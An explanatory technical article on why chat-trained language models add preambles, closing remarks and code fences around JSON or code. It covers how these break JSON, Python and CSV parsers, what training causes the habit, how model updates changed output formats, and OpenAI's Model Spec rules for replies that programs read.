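# Chat preambles and code fences in language model output that programs must parse

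## How programs read model replies, and how extra text breaks them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Most people use these models through a chat window, but software uses them too. A program sends a request and passes the reply to a database, a website or another program, often without a person reading it. The reply therefore has to be in a fixed format. This is usually JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text notation for lists and labelled fields, though tables are often sent as CSV (comma-separated values) and some programs ask for source code. Models trained for chat tend to supply the right data but surround it with text that is useful only to a human reader, such as a friendly opening sentence or an offer of more help. Most software can't skip over this text as a person would.

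The program sends a prompt to the model and receives a response through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a provider's servers accept from other software. The provider's own code fills in most of the response with bookkeeping, such as the length of the reply and the reason it ended. One field holds the model's text as a string, a sequence of characters with no structure beyond their order. The model generates this string one token at a time; a token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. Nothing in an ordinary text reply marks where the conversational text ends and the data begins, so if the model's first token is "Here" instead of an opening brace, the string that the program must parse also starts with "Here".

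The data or code that the program needs is the *payload*, and everything else in the reply is *wrapper text*. Three kinds of wrapper text are common. A *preamble* is an opening sentence before the payload, such as "Here is the JSON you asked for". A *closing remark* follows the payload. A *code fence* is a line of three or more backticks or tildes that opens or closes a code block in Markdown, the light markup that chat windows turn into formatted text. The opening fence often includes a language tag such as json. Chat models add wrapper text because of how developers train them. It causes errors in the *parser*, the part of a program that turns text into data and rejects text that breaks the format's rules.

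### JSON: one value and nothing else

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard also known as RFC 8259, defines a JSON text as one value with optional whitespace on either side. Whitespace here means only the space, tab, line feed and carriage return. The value may be an object in curly brackets, an array in square brackets, a string, a number, or one of the words true, false and null. The grammar does not allow any other text, such as a greeting or a comment, before or after the value.

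Take this small object as the payload:

    {"city": "Oslo", "country": "Norway"}

Python's standard function for reading JSON, `json.loads`, turns it into a dictionary with two entries. A chat model might well send this instead:

    Here is the JSON you asked for:

    ```json
    {"city": "Oslo", "country": "Norway"}
    ```

    Let me know if you need anything else.

For a string that is not a valid JSON document, the function raises an exception called JSONDecodeError, according to Debian's *json.rst*, a copy of the Python documentation that ships with the Linux distribution. Adding the pieces of wrapper text one at a time gives these messages:

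| What the string contains | Error from `json.loads` |
|---|---|
| Preamble, blank line, object | `Expecting value: line 1 column 1 (char 0)` |
| Object, blank line, closing remark | `Extra data: line 3 column 1 (char 39)` |
| Opening json fence, object, closing fence | `Expecting value: line 1 column 1 (char 0)` |
| Opening json fence, object, no closing fence | `Expecting value: line 1 column 1 (char 0)` |

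This pattern follows from the decoder's source code, of which the compiler project LLVM keeps a copy. The decoder skips any leading whitespace and tries to read one value. No JSON value can begin with the letter H or a backtick, so it fails at position 0, before reaching the payload. When a closing remark follows the JSON, the decoder reads the object, which takes up the first 37 characters, skips two line breaks, and compares its position with the length of the string. Text remains from position 39 onwards, so it reports "Extra data". A second JSON object after the first would cause the same error.

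Three of the four cases produce the same error message, and so does an empty reply. A missing closing fence often means that the reply hit its length limit, so the end of the object may be missing too, but the parser fails at the opening fence before it gets that far. If an error log keeps only the message, somebody has to look at the raw string to tell a reply with added chat from a truncated or empty one. An "Extra data" error can come from a preamble as well as a closing remark. A preamble that opens with "2 cities found:" triggers it at character 2, because the number 2 is a complete JSON value.

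JavaScript's `JSON.parse` function behaves much the same way. Mozilla's *SyntaxError* page lists its error messages, including "unexpected character", which fits a preamble or code fence, and "unexpected non-whitespace character after JSON data", which fits a closing remark.

Parsers don't have to be this strict. Bray's JSON standard requires a program that writes JSON to follow the grammar exactly, but lets a parser accept forms that are not JSON. A parser that skipped code fences would therefore comply with the standard. Python's decoder accepts the values NaN and Infinity, which the grammar forbids, but it does not accept fences.

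### Source code: legal from the first character

A language's compiler or interpreter is also a parser, and it starts at the first character of the file. If a model writes "Here is the function:" before a correct Python function, Python tries to parse the English sentence as a statement and raises a syntax error. Python parses a whole file before running any of it, so a closing remark after two hundred valid lines prevents all of them from running. Code fences also cause errors, as Python's *Lexical analysis* chapter lists the backtick as an error anywhere outside string literals and comments. Some extra text is legal Python, such as the word "Sure" on its own line. Python parses it as a variable name, and it fails only when the program runs and no variable of that name exists.

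Jupyter AI, an assistant for the Jupyter programming notebook, has a `--format code` option that puts the model's reply into a notebook cell as code. In *--format code only works sometimes, leads to syntax errors*, jaanli (2024), who was teaching beginners, reported that the reply was sometimes code and sometimes not, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Another participant in the discussion replied that many models had added explanatory text even when the prompt template forbade anything except code. jaanli wanted the tool to check the reply with a parser and immediately raise an error if it wasn't valid code, which would at least keep students from mistaking prose for code.

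### CSV: almost any sentence is a valid row

CSV is the awkward format because its rules exclude very little. *Common Format and MIME Type for Comma-Separated Values (CSV) Files* (RFC 4180; Shafranovich, 2005) documents common practice and does not set a standard. Records start on the first line, one per line, with commas between fields. The first line may be a header of column names, but nothing in the file marks it as one. An unquoted field may contain any printable ASCII character except the comma and the double quote, so most English sentences are valid fields, as is a line of three backticks. The text advises that every line have the same number of fields, but the formal grammar does not enforce this.

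Suppose a program asks for a table of two cities and gets this:

    Here are the cities, sorted by name:
    city,country
    Lima,Peru
    Oslo,Norway
    Let me know if you need more.

Given such a file and no column names, the `DictReader` in Python's *csv* module takes the names from the first row, according to the module's documentation. The columns here become "Here are the cities" and " sorted by name:", with the leading space kept. The real header becomes the first row of data. Lima and Oslo follow, and the closing remark becomes a fourth row, with None, Python's empty value, in the second column. Python raises no exception and gives no warning. A program that counts the rows finds four cities instead of two, and one that looks up "country" in a way that tolerates missing names gets no value for any row.

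The module has a strict setting, off by default, that raises an error on bad CSV, but it would not help here because the rules above allow this text. Other readers check more. In an example from DuckDB (2025), a database program, a reader set to expect three columns stops at a row with two and reports "Expected Number of Columns: 3 Found: 2". The error message also lists two workarounds, padding the row with empty values or skipping it, and padding would let a closing remark through as data. A column count is also a weak test because extra text can have the right number of fields. The preamble above contains one comma, so it has two fields, the same as the real rows.

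### Loud and silent failures

A *loud* failure raises an exception, a signal that stops the program unless other code catches it. A *silent* failure lets the program continue with wrong or missing data. JSON and Python parsers mostly fail loudly on wrapper text, while CSV readers often fail silently. Whether a failure is loud or silent also depends on how the code around the parser handles the exception.

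Agent Memory Server, open-source software from the database company Redis, stores what AI agents have learned from earlier conversations. It asked a model to pick out the people, products and topics in a text and return them as JSON. In the bug report *json.loads() fails on LLM responses wrapped in markdown code fences*, the developer bsbodden identified six places where the code passed the model's reply directly to `json.loads`. In production, a small Llama model had answered one request with a correct JSON object inside a code fence. Another reply had "Here are the extracted topics:" before the fenced object and "I found these topics in the text." after it.

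In the functions that extract entities and topics, the program failed three times, logged the error, and returned an empty list. An empty list is also the correct result for a text that mentions no entities, so the rest of the system handled it as a normal result and stored the memories without their labels. In the function that extracts whole memories, the same kind of reply also caused three failed attempts, but the program then raised a RetryError, which could crash the worker process. The crash is more disruptive at first, but the empty lists are probably worse over time because they can accumulate for weeks before anyone asks why searches return so few results.

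bsbodden also noted that the program was already asking the provider for JSON output through an API setting, and that many models ignored it. Plain retries did not rescue the request either, and it is easy to see why: a model with a steady habit of adding fences will most likely add them again.

People who build automations without writing code have the same problem but fewer tools to fix it. A user of Make, a service for linking web applications, described a case in *How to reliably parse Claude/LLM output that's wrapped in ```json code fences*. The user's chain collected news articles from a feed, had Anthropic's Claude summarise each one as JSON, parsed the JSON, and created a draft post in WordPress. Claude almost always added a fence, which stopped the chain at the parsing step with the error "Source is not valid JSON". The failure was fairly harmless, since no broken post reached the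 website, but it was hard to fix. Telling Claude to leave out the fences worked only some of the time. A formula meant to delete them left the field empty. When the user started Claude's reply with an opening brace, Claude added nothing, so the parser received only the brace.

How often a fence appears also matters. One user in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro inserting random text and format tokens around json responses* complained that every reply began with a json fence, which a developer will see in the first test. A fence that appears in only one reply out of two hundred can be missed in testing and then break the program for customers.

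### Three levels of success

A reply can parse and still be wrong, so it helps to distinguish three levels of correctness. *Syntactic validity* means that the output parses. *Schema conformance* means that it also has the fields and types required by a *schema*, a formal description usually written in a notation called JSON Schema. *Value correctness* means that the contents of the fields are right.

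Suppose the schema calls for an object with two text fields, city and country. The array `["Oslo", "Norway"]` is valid JSON but does not conform to the schema. The object `{"city": "Oslo", "country": "Sweden"}` conforms but gives the wrong country. In the Redis case, by contrast, a human could see the answer in the fenced replies, but the program got no data from them.

A fix for parsing can cause errors in the code that uses the parsed result. To repair the Redis bug, tylerhutcherson (2026), in *fix*, proposed a more forgiving parser that searches the reply for anything resembling JSON. An automated reviewer, Cursor Bugbot, found that if the model wrote "I found [3] entities" before the real object, the new parser would stop at the brackets and return the list [3], which is valid JSON but has the wrong shape. The next line of code would look for a field called "entities", which a list can't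 have, and raise an exception that the program did not catch. The old code would have rejected the same reply as invalid and handled the error. A human commenter recommended giving the provider a schema wherever the expected shape is known, and keeping the forgiving parser for models that support schemas badly.

Developers have seven main fixes to choose from, and they often combine several:

- *Instructions* are sentences in the prompt that ask for the payload alone.
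- *Prefill* means that the developer writes the first characters of the reply, such as an opening brace, and the model must continue from them.
- *Extraction* is code that looks for the payload inside the reply; the library documentation in Instructor's *json extraction* describes trying a direct parse first, then fenced blocks, then matching braces, with repairs to broken JSON as a last resort.
- *Retries* send the request again after a failure, sometimes with the error message attached.
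- *JSON mode* is an API setting meant to make the reply valid JSON, without fixing which fields it has.
- *Function calling*, also called tool use, is an API feature in which the model returns a function's name and arguments in a field separate from its prose.
- *Constrained decoding* blocks every token that would break a given grammar or schema before the model's next token is chosen.

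## Why chat-trained models add greetings and code fences

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. This stage is called *pretraining*, and it produces a *base model*. A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question by repeating it or adding several more. To turn the base model into an assistant, the developer usually fine-tunes it on example conversations and then applies *preference training*, which makes it more likely to give replies that people, or a model imitating their judgements, rate higher.

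Any of these stages could teach a model to add wrapper text. Most of the evidence suggests that models learn preambles and closing remarks from the example conversations. The source of code fences is harder to trace. Fences are common in pretraining text, and people have a reason to prefer them in a chat window, but researchers have studied them much less closely than bold text and bulleted lists.

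### Pretraining text is full of fences

Many of the pages that models learn from are in Markdown. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, points to GitHub and Stack Exchange, which both use Markdown and supply text to public training collections such as The Pile. On pages like these, JSON usually sits inside a code fence, often below a sentence that introduces it, so a model that predicts them well has already learned the pattern that breaks parsers.

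There are no precise public figures for how much pretraining text is Markdown. *MDEval* (2025) argues that models must learn to write Markdown during fine-tuning rather than pretraining, because developers often strip it out of pretraining text, as Meta did for Llama 3.

Freeburg compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with its chat-tuned version. Each wrote ten essays of about 1,000 words. The base model's essays contained a total of 28 headings, bullet points, numbered lists and pieces of bold text, while the chat-tuned model's contained 5. Chat tuning reduced the formatting here, so at least some of it came from pretraining. But the comparison covers only one small model and ten essays from each version, and it doesn't count code fences. The chat-tuned model's rate also varied between tests. It produced about 0.5 of these features per 1,000 words in this comparison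 and 1.9 in another of Freeburg's tests.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) report a result in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* that seems to conflict with this. They replaced every word in models' replies with "xxx", leaving only the Markdown (including code blocks), and trained a classifier to guess which of four models had written each reply. It was right 77.7% of the time for chat-tuned models and 38.5% for base models, compared with 25% by chance. They attribute the gap to base models writing mostly plain text. However, the chat-tuned models were answering conversational prompts, while the base models were continuing text from web pages, which rarely calls for a code fence. The gap therefore reflects the prompts as well as the training.

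Pretraining may also explain why models handle some formats better than others. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on 15 output formats and estimated their accuracy among replies that followed the requested format. Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B each scored about 16 percentage points higher when answering in JSON than in YAML, another notation for labelled data. When the prompt asked for a Python list, Gemma tended to write a Python program. The researchers attribute these differences to uneven training data, which makes the tokens of some formats more probable from the start. This is a hypothesis, and they did not examine other possible causes, such as the models' architecture.

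They showed that a little extra training can override the bias. They fine-tuned ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on 6,500 examples, with more examples of the formats it handled badly. The variance in its accuracy across seven ways of marking an answer fell from 235.33 to 0.71, so the standard deviation fell from about 15 percentage points to less than 1.

### Example conversations teach the opening words

The best-known evidence on greetings comes from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023). They had a chat-tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the reply so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. They called the position "unshifted" if the token ranked first and "shifted" if it ranked below third, which meant the base model would have been unlikely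 to choose it.

Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the chat models' tokens were also the base model's top-ranked token, and 92.2% were in its top three. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Here", "However" and "Thank", and they appeared in both preambles and closing remarks. "Here" often led into a list, and "Rem", the start of "Remember", led into a closing summary. The chat models also often produced invitations to ask more questions.

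The differences were largest at the beginning of the reply and shrank quickly. After about five tokens, the chat model's token was on average among the base model's five most likely. The method causes part of this drop, because the base model is given the chat model's opening and continues in the same manner. But the opening matters most for a program that needs JSON, because that is where the parser fails.

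Lin and colleagues also provide the best evidence on which training stage is responsible. They compared three tuned models with their base models. Llama 2 Chat had both fine-tuning and preference training, while Vicuna and Mistral Instruct had only been fine-tuned on examples. In each comparison, only 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted, and the frequently shifted tokens, which included "Here", were similar across all three. Preference training therefore isn't necessary for this style. Fine-tuning may not be necessary either, since base models gave assistant-like replies when the prompt included three example answers that each opened by affirming the question and ended with a friendly summary.

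Later work has mostly supported this. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also found that most of what the later training adds is in the first few positions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) used a smaller chat model to nudge a 70-billion-parameter base model and concluded that a few stylistic tokens, such as "Sure", can steer it into the narrow range of continuations typical of chat models. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the token comparison on reasoning and maths problems and found that GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, changed the base model's token choices much less than fine-tuning on examples did. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than this research suggests, but that objection doesn't apply to greetings.

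Many of the example conversations now come from other models, and a model trained on them picks up their style. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. This reduced a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. When they instead fine-tuned copies of one base model on replies from two different models, the classifier could separate the copies 98.9% of the time. Opening words are part of this style. Among the chat models they studied, the first token alone identified the source about half the time, with ChatGPT favouring "Certainly" and Claude often starting from the text in the prompt. A model trained on another model's replies probably learns its preambles too.

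### Raters see the fence as a neat box

In preference training, a rater typically sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. A *reward model* learns from many such choices to score replies, and the developer then trains the language model to produce replies that score highly.

A reply's appearance on screen can affect which reply a rater chooses. Most chat windows show fenced JSON in a separate box with its line breaks and indentation intact. Without a fence, the Markdown renderer may run the lines together into a paragraph. Raters therefore have good reason to prefer the fenced version, and the reward model learns from such preferences to score fences higher.

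Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured this kind of preference for several formats. They took replies that contained a given feature, removed only that feature, and asked various judges to choose between the two versions, with 200 pairs for each feature. A judge that ignored the feature would pick the original 50% of the time. These are the results for bold text, lists and affirmative phrases:

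| Judge | Bold | List | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 85% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 59.5% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 93.5% | 47.75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50% | 21% |

Six of the seven judges favoured bold text, most of them overwhelmingly. They disagreed about affirmative phrases, and three clearly preferred replies without one. This disagreement is another reason to doubt that preference training is the main source of preambles. Zhang and colleagues did not test code fences.

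A reward model can learn a bias toward formatting from very little data. In one experiment, a reward model trained on a cleaned dataset of 71,600 pairs picked the version of a reply with bold text 57.5% of the time. Adding about 500 pairs in which the bold version always won, or 0.7% of the data, raised that figure to 88%. Language models trained with such reward models began to use more bold text and lists. The effect was stronger when the language model kept generating new replies for the reward model to score, because it is easier to raise the score by adding formatting than by improving the content.

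Researchers have since treated formatting bias as a standard flaw to look for in reward models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a test called RM-Bench, which rewrites each reply in three styles (short, detailed plain text, and detailed Markdown) and checks whether a reward model still prefers the better content when the worse reply has the richer style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes the exclamation mark in "Sure!" among the features it corrects for. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added biased pairs in much the same way as Zhang and colleagues, then removed most of the resulting bias, bringing the preference for bold text and lists back to nearly 50%.

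Raters don't always prefer the more formatted reply, however. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a newer preference dataset for superficial patterns and found that, in one part of it, length and formatting mainly indicated the *rejected* reply. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test set from cases in which people had voted against a reply that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown.

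The largest set of human votes shows only a weak link between code blocks and winning. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare replies from two anonymous models. It adjusted for which models wrote the replies and for other formatting. A one-standard-deviation increase in bold text went with 19% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into about 54 to 46. The figures were 9.1% for headings, 6.6% for lists and 0.8% for code blocks. The code-block figure could easily be chance, although it rose to a statistically significant 2.4% when the paper also adjusted for length and language. These are correlations across every kind of question, so they don't show how often people would choose fenced JSON over the same JSON without a fence.

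### How a small reward becomes a strong habit

Even a slight preference can have a large effect after training. Developers usually reward the language model for high scores but penalise it for drifting too far from the model they started with. Let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving reply y, r(y) the reward, and β (beta) the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the probabilities p that maximise

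    average reward − β × KL(p, p₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/p₀) over replies drawn from p. The best possible solution has a simple form:

    p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula into the first expression gives β log Z − β × KL(p, p*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when p equals p*, so p* is the solution.

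*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives this result for language models, and *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) writes it with an explicit beta. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) explains that the result is older than both papers and that physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann distribution. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model, because DPO starts from the same equation, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows.

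As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that a model can give only two replies to a request, and that both contain exactly the same JSON. It starts with a probability of 0.7 for the bare reply and 0.3 for the fenced one. Since the content is identical, the rewards differ only by a bonus for the fence. If the bonus is 0.2 and beta is 0.1, training multiplies the fenced reply's weight by exp(2), or about 7.39. The fenced share becomes 0.3 × 7.39 / (0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7), which is about 76%. The table shows this case and four others, all with the same beta:

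| Fenced share before | Reward bonus for the fence | Fenced share after |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2 | 76% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 98% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 7% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 30% | −0.2 | 5% |

Reward models usually assume that one reply beats another with probability 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between their scores. Under this formula, a bonus of 0.2 means that raters choose the fenced reply only 55% of the time, yet that slight preference can produce fences in 76% of replies. Real training often stops before it reaches this solution, so the numbers show the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

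The table also shows why it is hard to tell how much each stage contributes. Pretraining and fine-tuning set the starting share, preference training multiplies the odds, and the same bonus has very different results at 1% and at 30%. The stages also aren't fully independent, because developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that some biases carry over in this way, though it concerns values rather than formatting. The last row shows that a small penalty would nearly remove the habit.

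### The request doesn't show who will read the reply

A code fence helps people reading a reply in a chat window but can break a program that parses it, so a model should ideally add one only for human readers. But providers commonly use the same trained weights for both. If a person types "List three Norwegian cities as JSON" into a chat window and a program sends the same words through the API, with no other instructions, the model receives the same input. It therefore assigns the same probability to each possible reply and adds fences at the same rate for both.

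People also ask for JSON in chat windows, often to copy it into a file, so a request for JSON doesn't always mean that a program will parse the reply. A provider also can't assume that a program will parse every API response, because many companies build their own chat windows on the API, and their users want formatted text.

OpenAI lets developers explicitly request Markdown from some models. According to its documentation, as quoted in the forum thread *O1 API doesn't separate code blocks with three backticks*, its reasoning models in the API avoid Markdown from the December 2024 version of o1 onwards, unless the first line of the developer's message contains the words "Formatting re-enabled". A developer started the thread because code fences had disappeared after a switch to o1 from models that included them by default. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models,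 noticed plain bullet characters in o3-mini's replies and at first took them for a bug. The phrase doesn't always restore Markdown, as a user reported in *o3 / o4-mini Restore Markdown Formatting* that o3 and o4-mini kept returning plain text even when it was included.

### Is it just weak instruction following?

A simpler explanation is that models add fences because they are bad at following instructions. Oliveira (2026) takes roughly this view in *Less Is More*, after building an Android word game around models small enough to run on a phone. These models frequently put JSON inside code fences or mixed it with ordinary sentences, whereas Oliveira writes that large cloud models almost always return valid JSON when asked.

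How often a model wraps its answers in code fences depends on the model family and the prompt as well as on ability. Large, capable models sometimes do it too. GPT-4o fenced every reply in one test (see the section on instructions and prefilled replies). *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of Markdown errors, gives an example from Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt asked for a short slide presentation as a Markdown file and didn't mention fences. Claude put the whole answer inside one fence and used the same three backticks for the code examples within it, so the outer block ended too early. *LatentMD* describes such wrapping as uncommon today. Llama models, including a small one with 8 billion parameters, almost never did it, with a rate of 1.6% across the family.

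Freeburg's essays help distinguish a model's default formatting from its ability to follow formatting instructions. With no instruction about format, GPT-4.1 produced 6.3 Markdown features per 1,000 words, over three times as many as the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt asked for plain prose, eleven of the twelve models tested, including these two, dropped to zero. GPT-4.1 could therefore follow the instruction, and had used Markdown earlier because the prompt didn't rule it out.

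A model may add fences even when the prompt forbids them. The Make user in the previous section told Claude to leave them out, and it complied only some of the time. Compliance depends on training as well as a model's general ability. ChatGPT used the requested answer format 72.99% of the time before Do and colleagues fine-tuned it on their 6,500 examples, and 99.58% of the time afterwards.

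## How model updates change the default format

A few thousand training examples were enough to change ChatGPT's answer format in Do and colleagues' experiment. Providers retrain their models regularly, so a program can start receiving code fences even though nobody has changed its prompt or parser. The best-documented case dates from 2023. The models are long out of date, but the researchers scored the same replies with and without the wrapper text, so their results show exactly how much it lowered the scores.

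### Fifty programming problems

In mid-2023, OpenAI's API offered two *snapshots* (dated versions) each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, one from March and one from June. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots on 50 "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website that automatically checks programming solutions. The paper used the newest problems, whose earliest public solutions dated from December 2022, to reduce the chance that the models had seen the answers in training.

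Each prompt contained the problem and a Python template, and told the model to produce only the code. Chen and colleagues sent every reply, unedited, to LeetCode's online judge. The judge accepted a reply if it was valid Python and passed the problem's tests. Later they removed any non-code text from the replies and scored them again:

| Model version | Accepted as sent | Accepted without non-code text |
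|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

In the example Chen and colleagues print, GPT-4's two replies are nearly identical, except that the June version adds a few comments and puts the code inside a fence labelled python. The comments are harmless, but Python can't parse the backticks.

Each problem is worth two percentage points, so the June version of GPT-4 solved 35 problems. The judge accepted only 5 of those solutions as sent and rejected the other 30 because of wrapper text. In March, it had rejected none of GPT-4's correct solutions for that reason. GPT-3.5 already had the problem in March, when wrapper text caused 12 of its 23 correct solutions to be rejected, and the update made it worse, with 23 of 24 rejected in June.

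GPT-4's drop from 26 accepted replies to 5 is much too large to be chance. The improvement in its underlying code, from 26 correct solutions to 35 in a set of 50, is less certain and could be luck.

### Did GPT-4 get worse?

The first version of the paper, from July 2023, reported only the "as sent" scores, and many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that these readers were confusing capability with behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, so providers do it regularly, and it can change how a model answers without changing what it can do. They also objected that Chen and colleagues had checked only whether the code would run, not whether it was correct, so the newer model's attempt to be more helpful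 counted against it.

The point about correctness was partly mistaken. Even in the first version, Chen and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if LeetCode's judge accepted it and it passed the unit tests. The problem was that they counted both incorrect code and correct code inside a fence as failures, so the score couldn't show which had become more common.

The stripped scores in the later version show that GPT-4's code was no worse in June and may have been better, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would predict. Chen and colleagues accepted that correctness had improved, but still considered the failure to follow the "code only" instruction a problematic change. They also changed the heading of this part of the paper to refer to formatting instructions instead of verbose code that doesn't run.

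*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* also revised its maths test. In the paper's first version, GPT-4 had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". The paper's later version used equal numbers of primes and composites, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

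Both sides were right about the code because they were describing different programs. The update cut the success rate from 52% to 10% for a program that ran GPT-4's replies directly, but raised it from 52% to 70% for one that stripped the non-code text first. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warned that software built on the API might break when the model's behaviour changes.

The later version of the paper also tested whether GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general. When Chen and colleagues told it to answer yes or no in square brackets, its compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version still put its answers in brackets but capitalised the first letter. A person would hardly notice this change, but it would make a program that compares the reply with "[yes]" character by character reject the answer.

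GPT-4's performance fell more between versions on combined instructions than on single ones. Its success at removing quotation marks, adding a comma to each word, or capitalising letters changed by no more than 4 percentage points when it was given only one of these tasks. When it had to remove quotation marks and add commas together, its success fell by 24 points. Requests for JSON also often combine formatting rules, such as "no fences" and "no explanation", so testing each rule separately could miss a problem.

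### An update that fixed a parsing problem

The later version also includes a case in which the June update helped. Chen and colleagues used the standard *agent* from LangChain, a popular framework for building software around language models. In an agent, the model chooses actions and other code carries them out. This one searched Wikipedia to answer questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that often require facts from more than one source.

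With GPT-4, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. LangChain's code required the model to write an action in square brackets followed by text. In one example, the March version correctly identified two politicians as Democrats but didn't use this format, so the agent returned the error "could not parse LLM Output" instead of the answer.

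Chen and colleagues offer the format problem as one explanation for the low March score, but they don't report how many answers it affected. They also don't give stripped scores here, as they do for code, so some of the improvement may have come from better searching or reasoning. GPT-3.5's score instead fell by almost 9 percentage points, and in the same example its June version failed to find information that its March version had found.

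The March version of GPT-4 followed the "code only" instruction so well that removing extra text from its replies made no difference, but it had trouble with LangChain's format. A model's success with one format is therefore weak evidence that the same version will follow another.

### OpenAI's rules for people and programs

Narayanan and Kapoor regarded changes like these as unintended effects of fine-tuning. OpenAI has since published the defaults it wants in its *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave. The first draft (2024) was meant to guide the researchers and labellers who create data for preference training.

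OpenAI's draft described a message setting called `interactive`. Its default value, true, called for Markdown and a chatty style. When a developer set it to false, the model was supposed to use minimal formatting and return only the requested content, so Python code would arrive without backticks. The model could have used the setting to tell whether a person or a program would read the reply. OpenAI was still building support for the setting at the time and had not yet used the draft in that form. The draft also noted that users benefit when default behaviour stays stable over time.

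The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) keeps the distinction but replaces the setting with clues in the request. The model should assume it is talking to a person unless the request includes a JSON schema in the `response_format` field or an instruction such as "just the code, with no formatting". When it is talking to a person, OpenAI encourages it to put code in a fence even if the code is the whole reply.

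In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks for an HTML form "with no markdown formatting". The right reply is the bare form, and "Sure!" followed by the form in a code fence is a violation. If the developer leaves out the words about Markdown, OpenAI considers the fenced reply good and the bare form bad.

OpenAI therefore sometimes intends a fence around JSON, if "code" in this rule includes JSON. If a program sends "List three Norwegian cities as JSON" through the API with no other instruction, a model that follows the rule will assume a human reader and can add a fence. A model that followed the *Model Spec* more closely would add that fence more consistently, so a developer who doesn't want it has to state that a program will read the reply.

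The rule also covers clarifying questions, which are useful in a chat but leave a parser with no payload. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer wants some Python translated into JavaScript, with only valid code in the output. Asking where the code will run would violate the rule. The good reply assumes Node.js, a common environment for running JavaScript, and says so in a code comment. This works because JavaScript ignores comments, but JSON doesn't allow them, so a comment in a JSON reply would break the parser.

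OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* again in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the rule on output for programs, so the rule probably still applies.

### Do the models follow these rules?

OpenAI's models don't always behave as described in its *Model Spec*, which the company calls a north star. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested several of these models on 596 short conversations. They had GPT-5 Thinking grade each reply from 1 to 7, using the *Model Spec* and a short rubric. They took the median of five grades and counted 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

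Guo and Wolfe covered every policy section of the *Model Spec*, including "Do the best work", which contains the rule on output for programs. GPT-5 Thinking beat GPT-4o by almost 30 percentage points in that section. However, the section also deals with factual accuracy and creativity, and they don't give a separate figure for output to programs. A separate figure wouldn't mean much anyway, because they spread the 596 prompts over 225 requirements, an average of fewer than three each.

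One of OpenAI's examples resembles the parsing problem. A developer tells the model to reply with a single haiku and nothing else, and then a user asks for three. The reply complies only if it is one haiku with no other text. So OpenAI tests for extra text in at least some situations, but a developer can't use the overall scores to estimate how many replies a JSON parser will reject.

### Defaults differ between ChatGPT and the API

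OpenAI's reasoning models from o1 onwards have a different default in the API, where they avoid Markdown unless the developer asks for it. A developer therefore can't predict the format of an API reply from the *Model Spec* alone.

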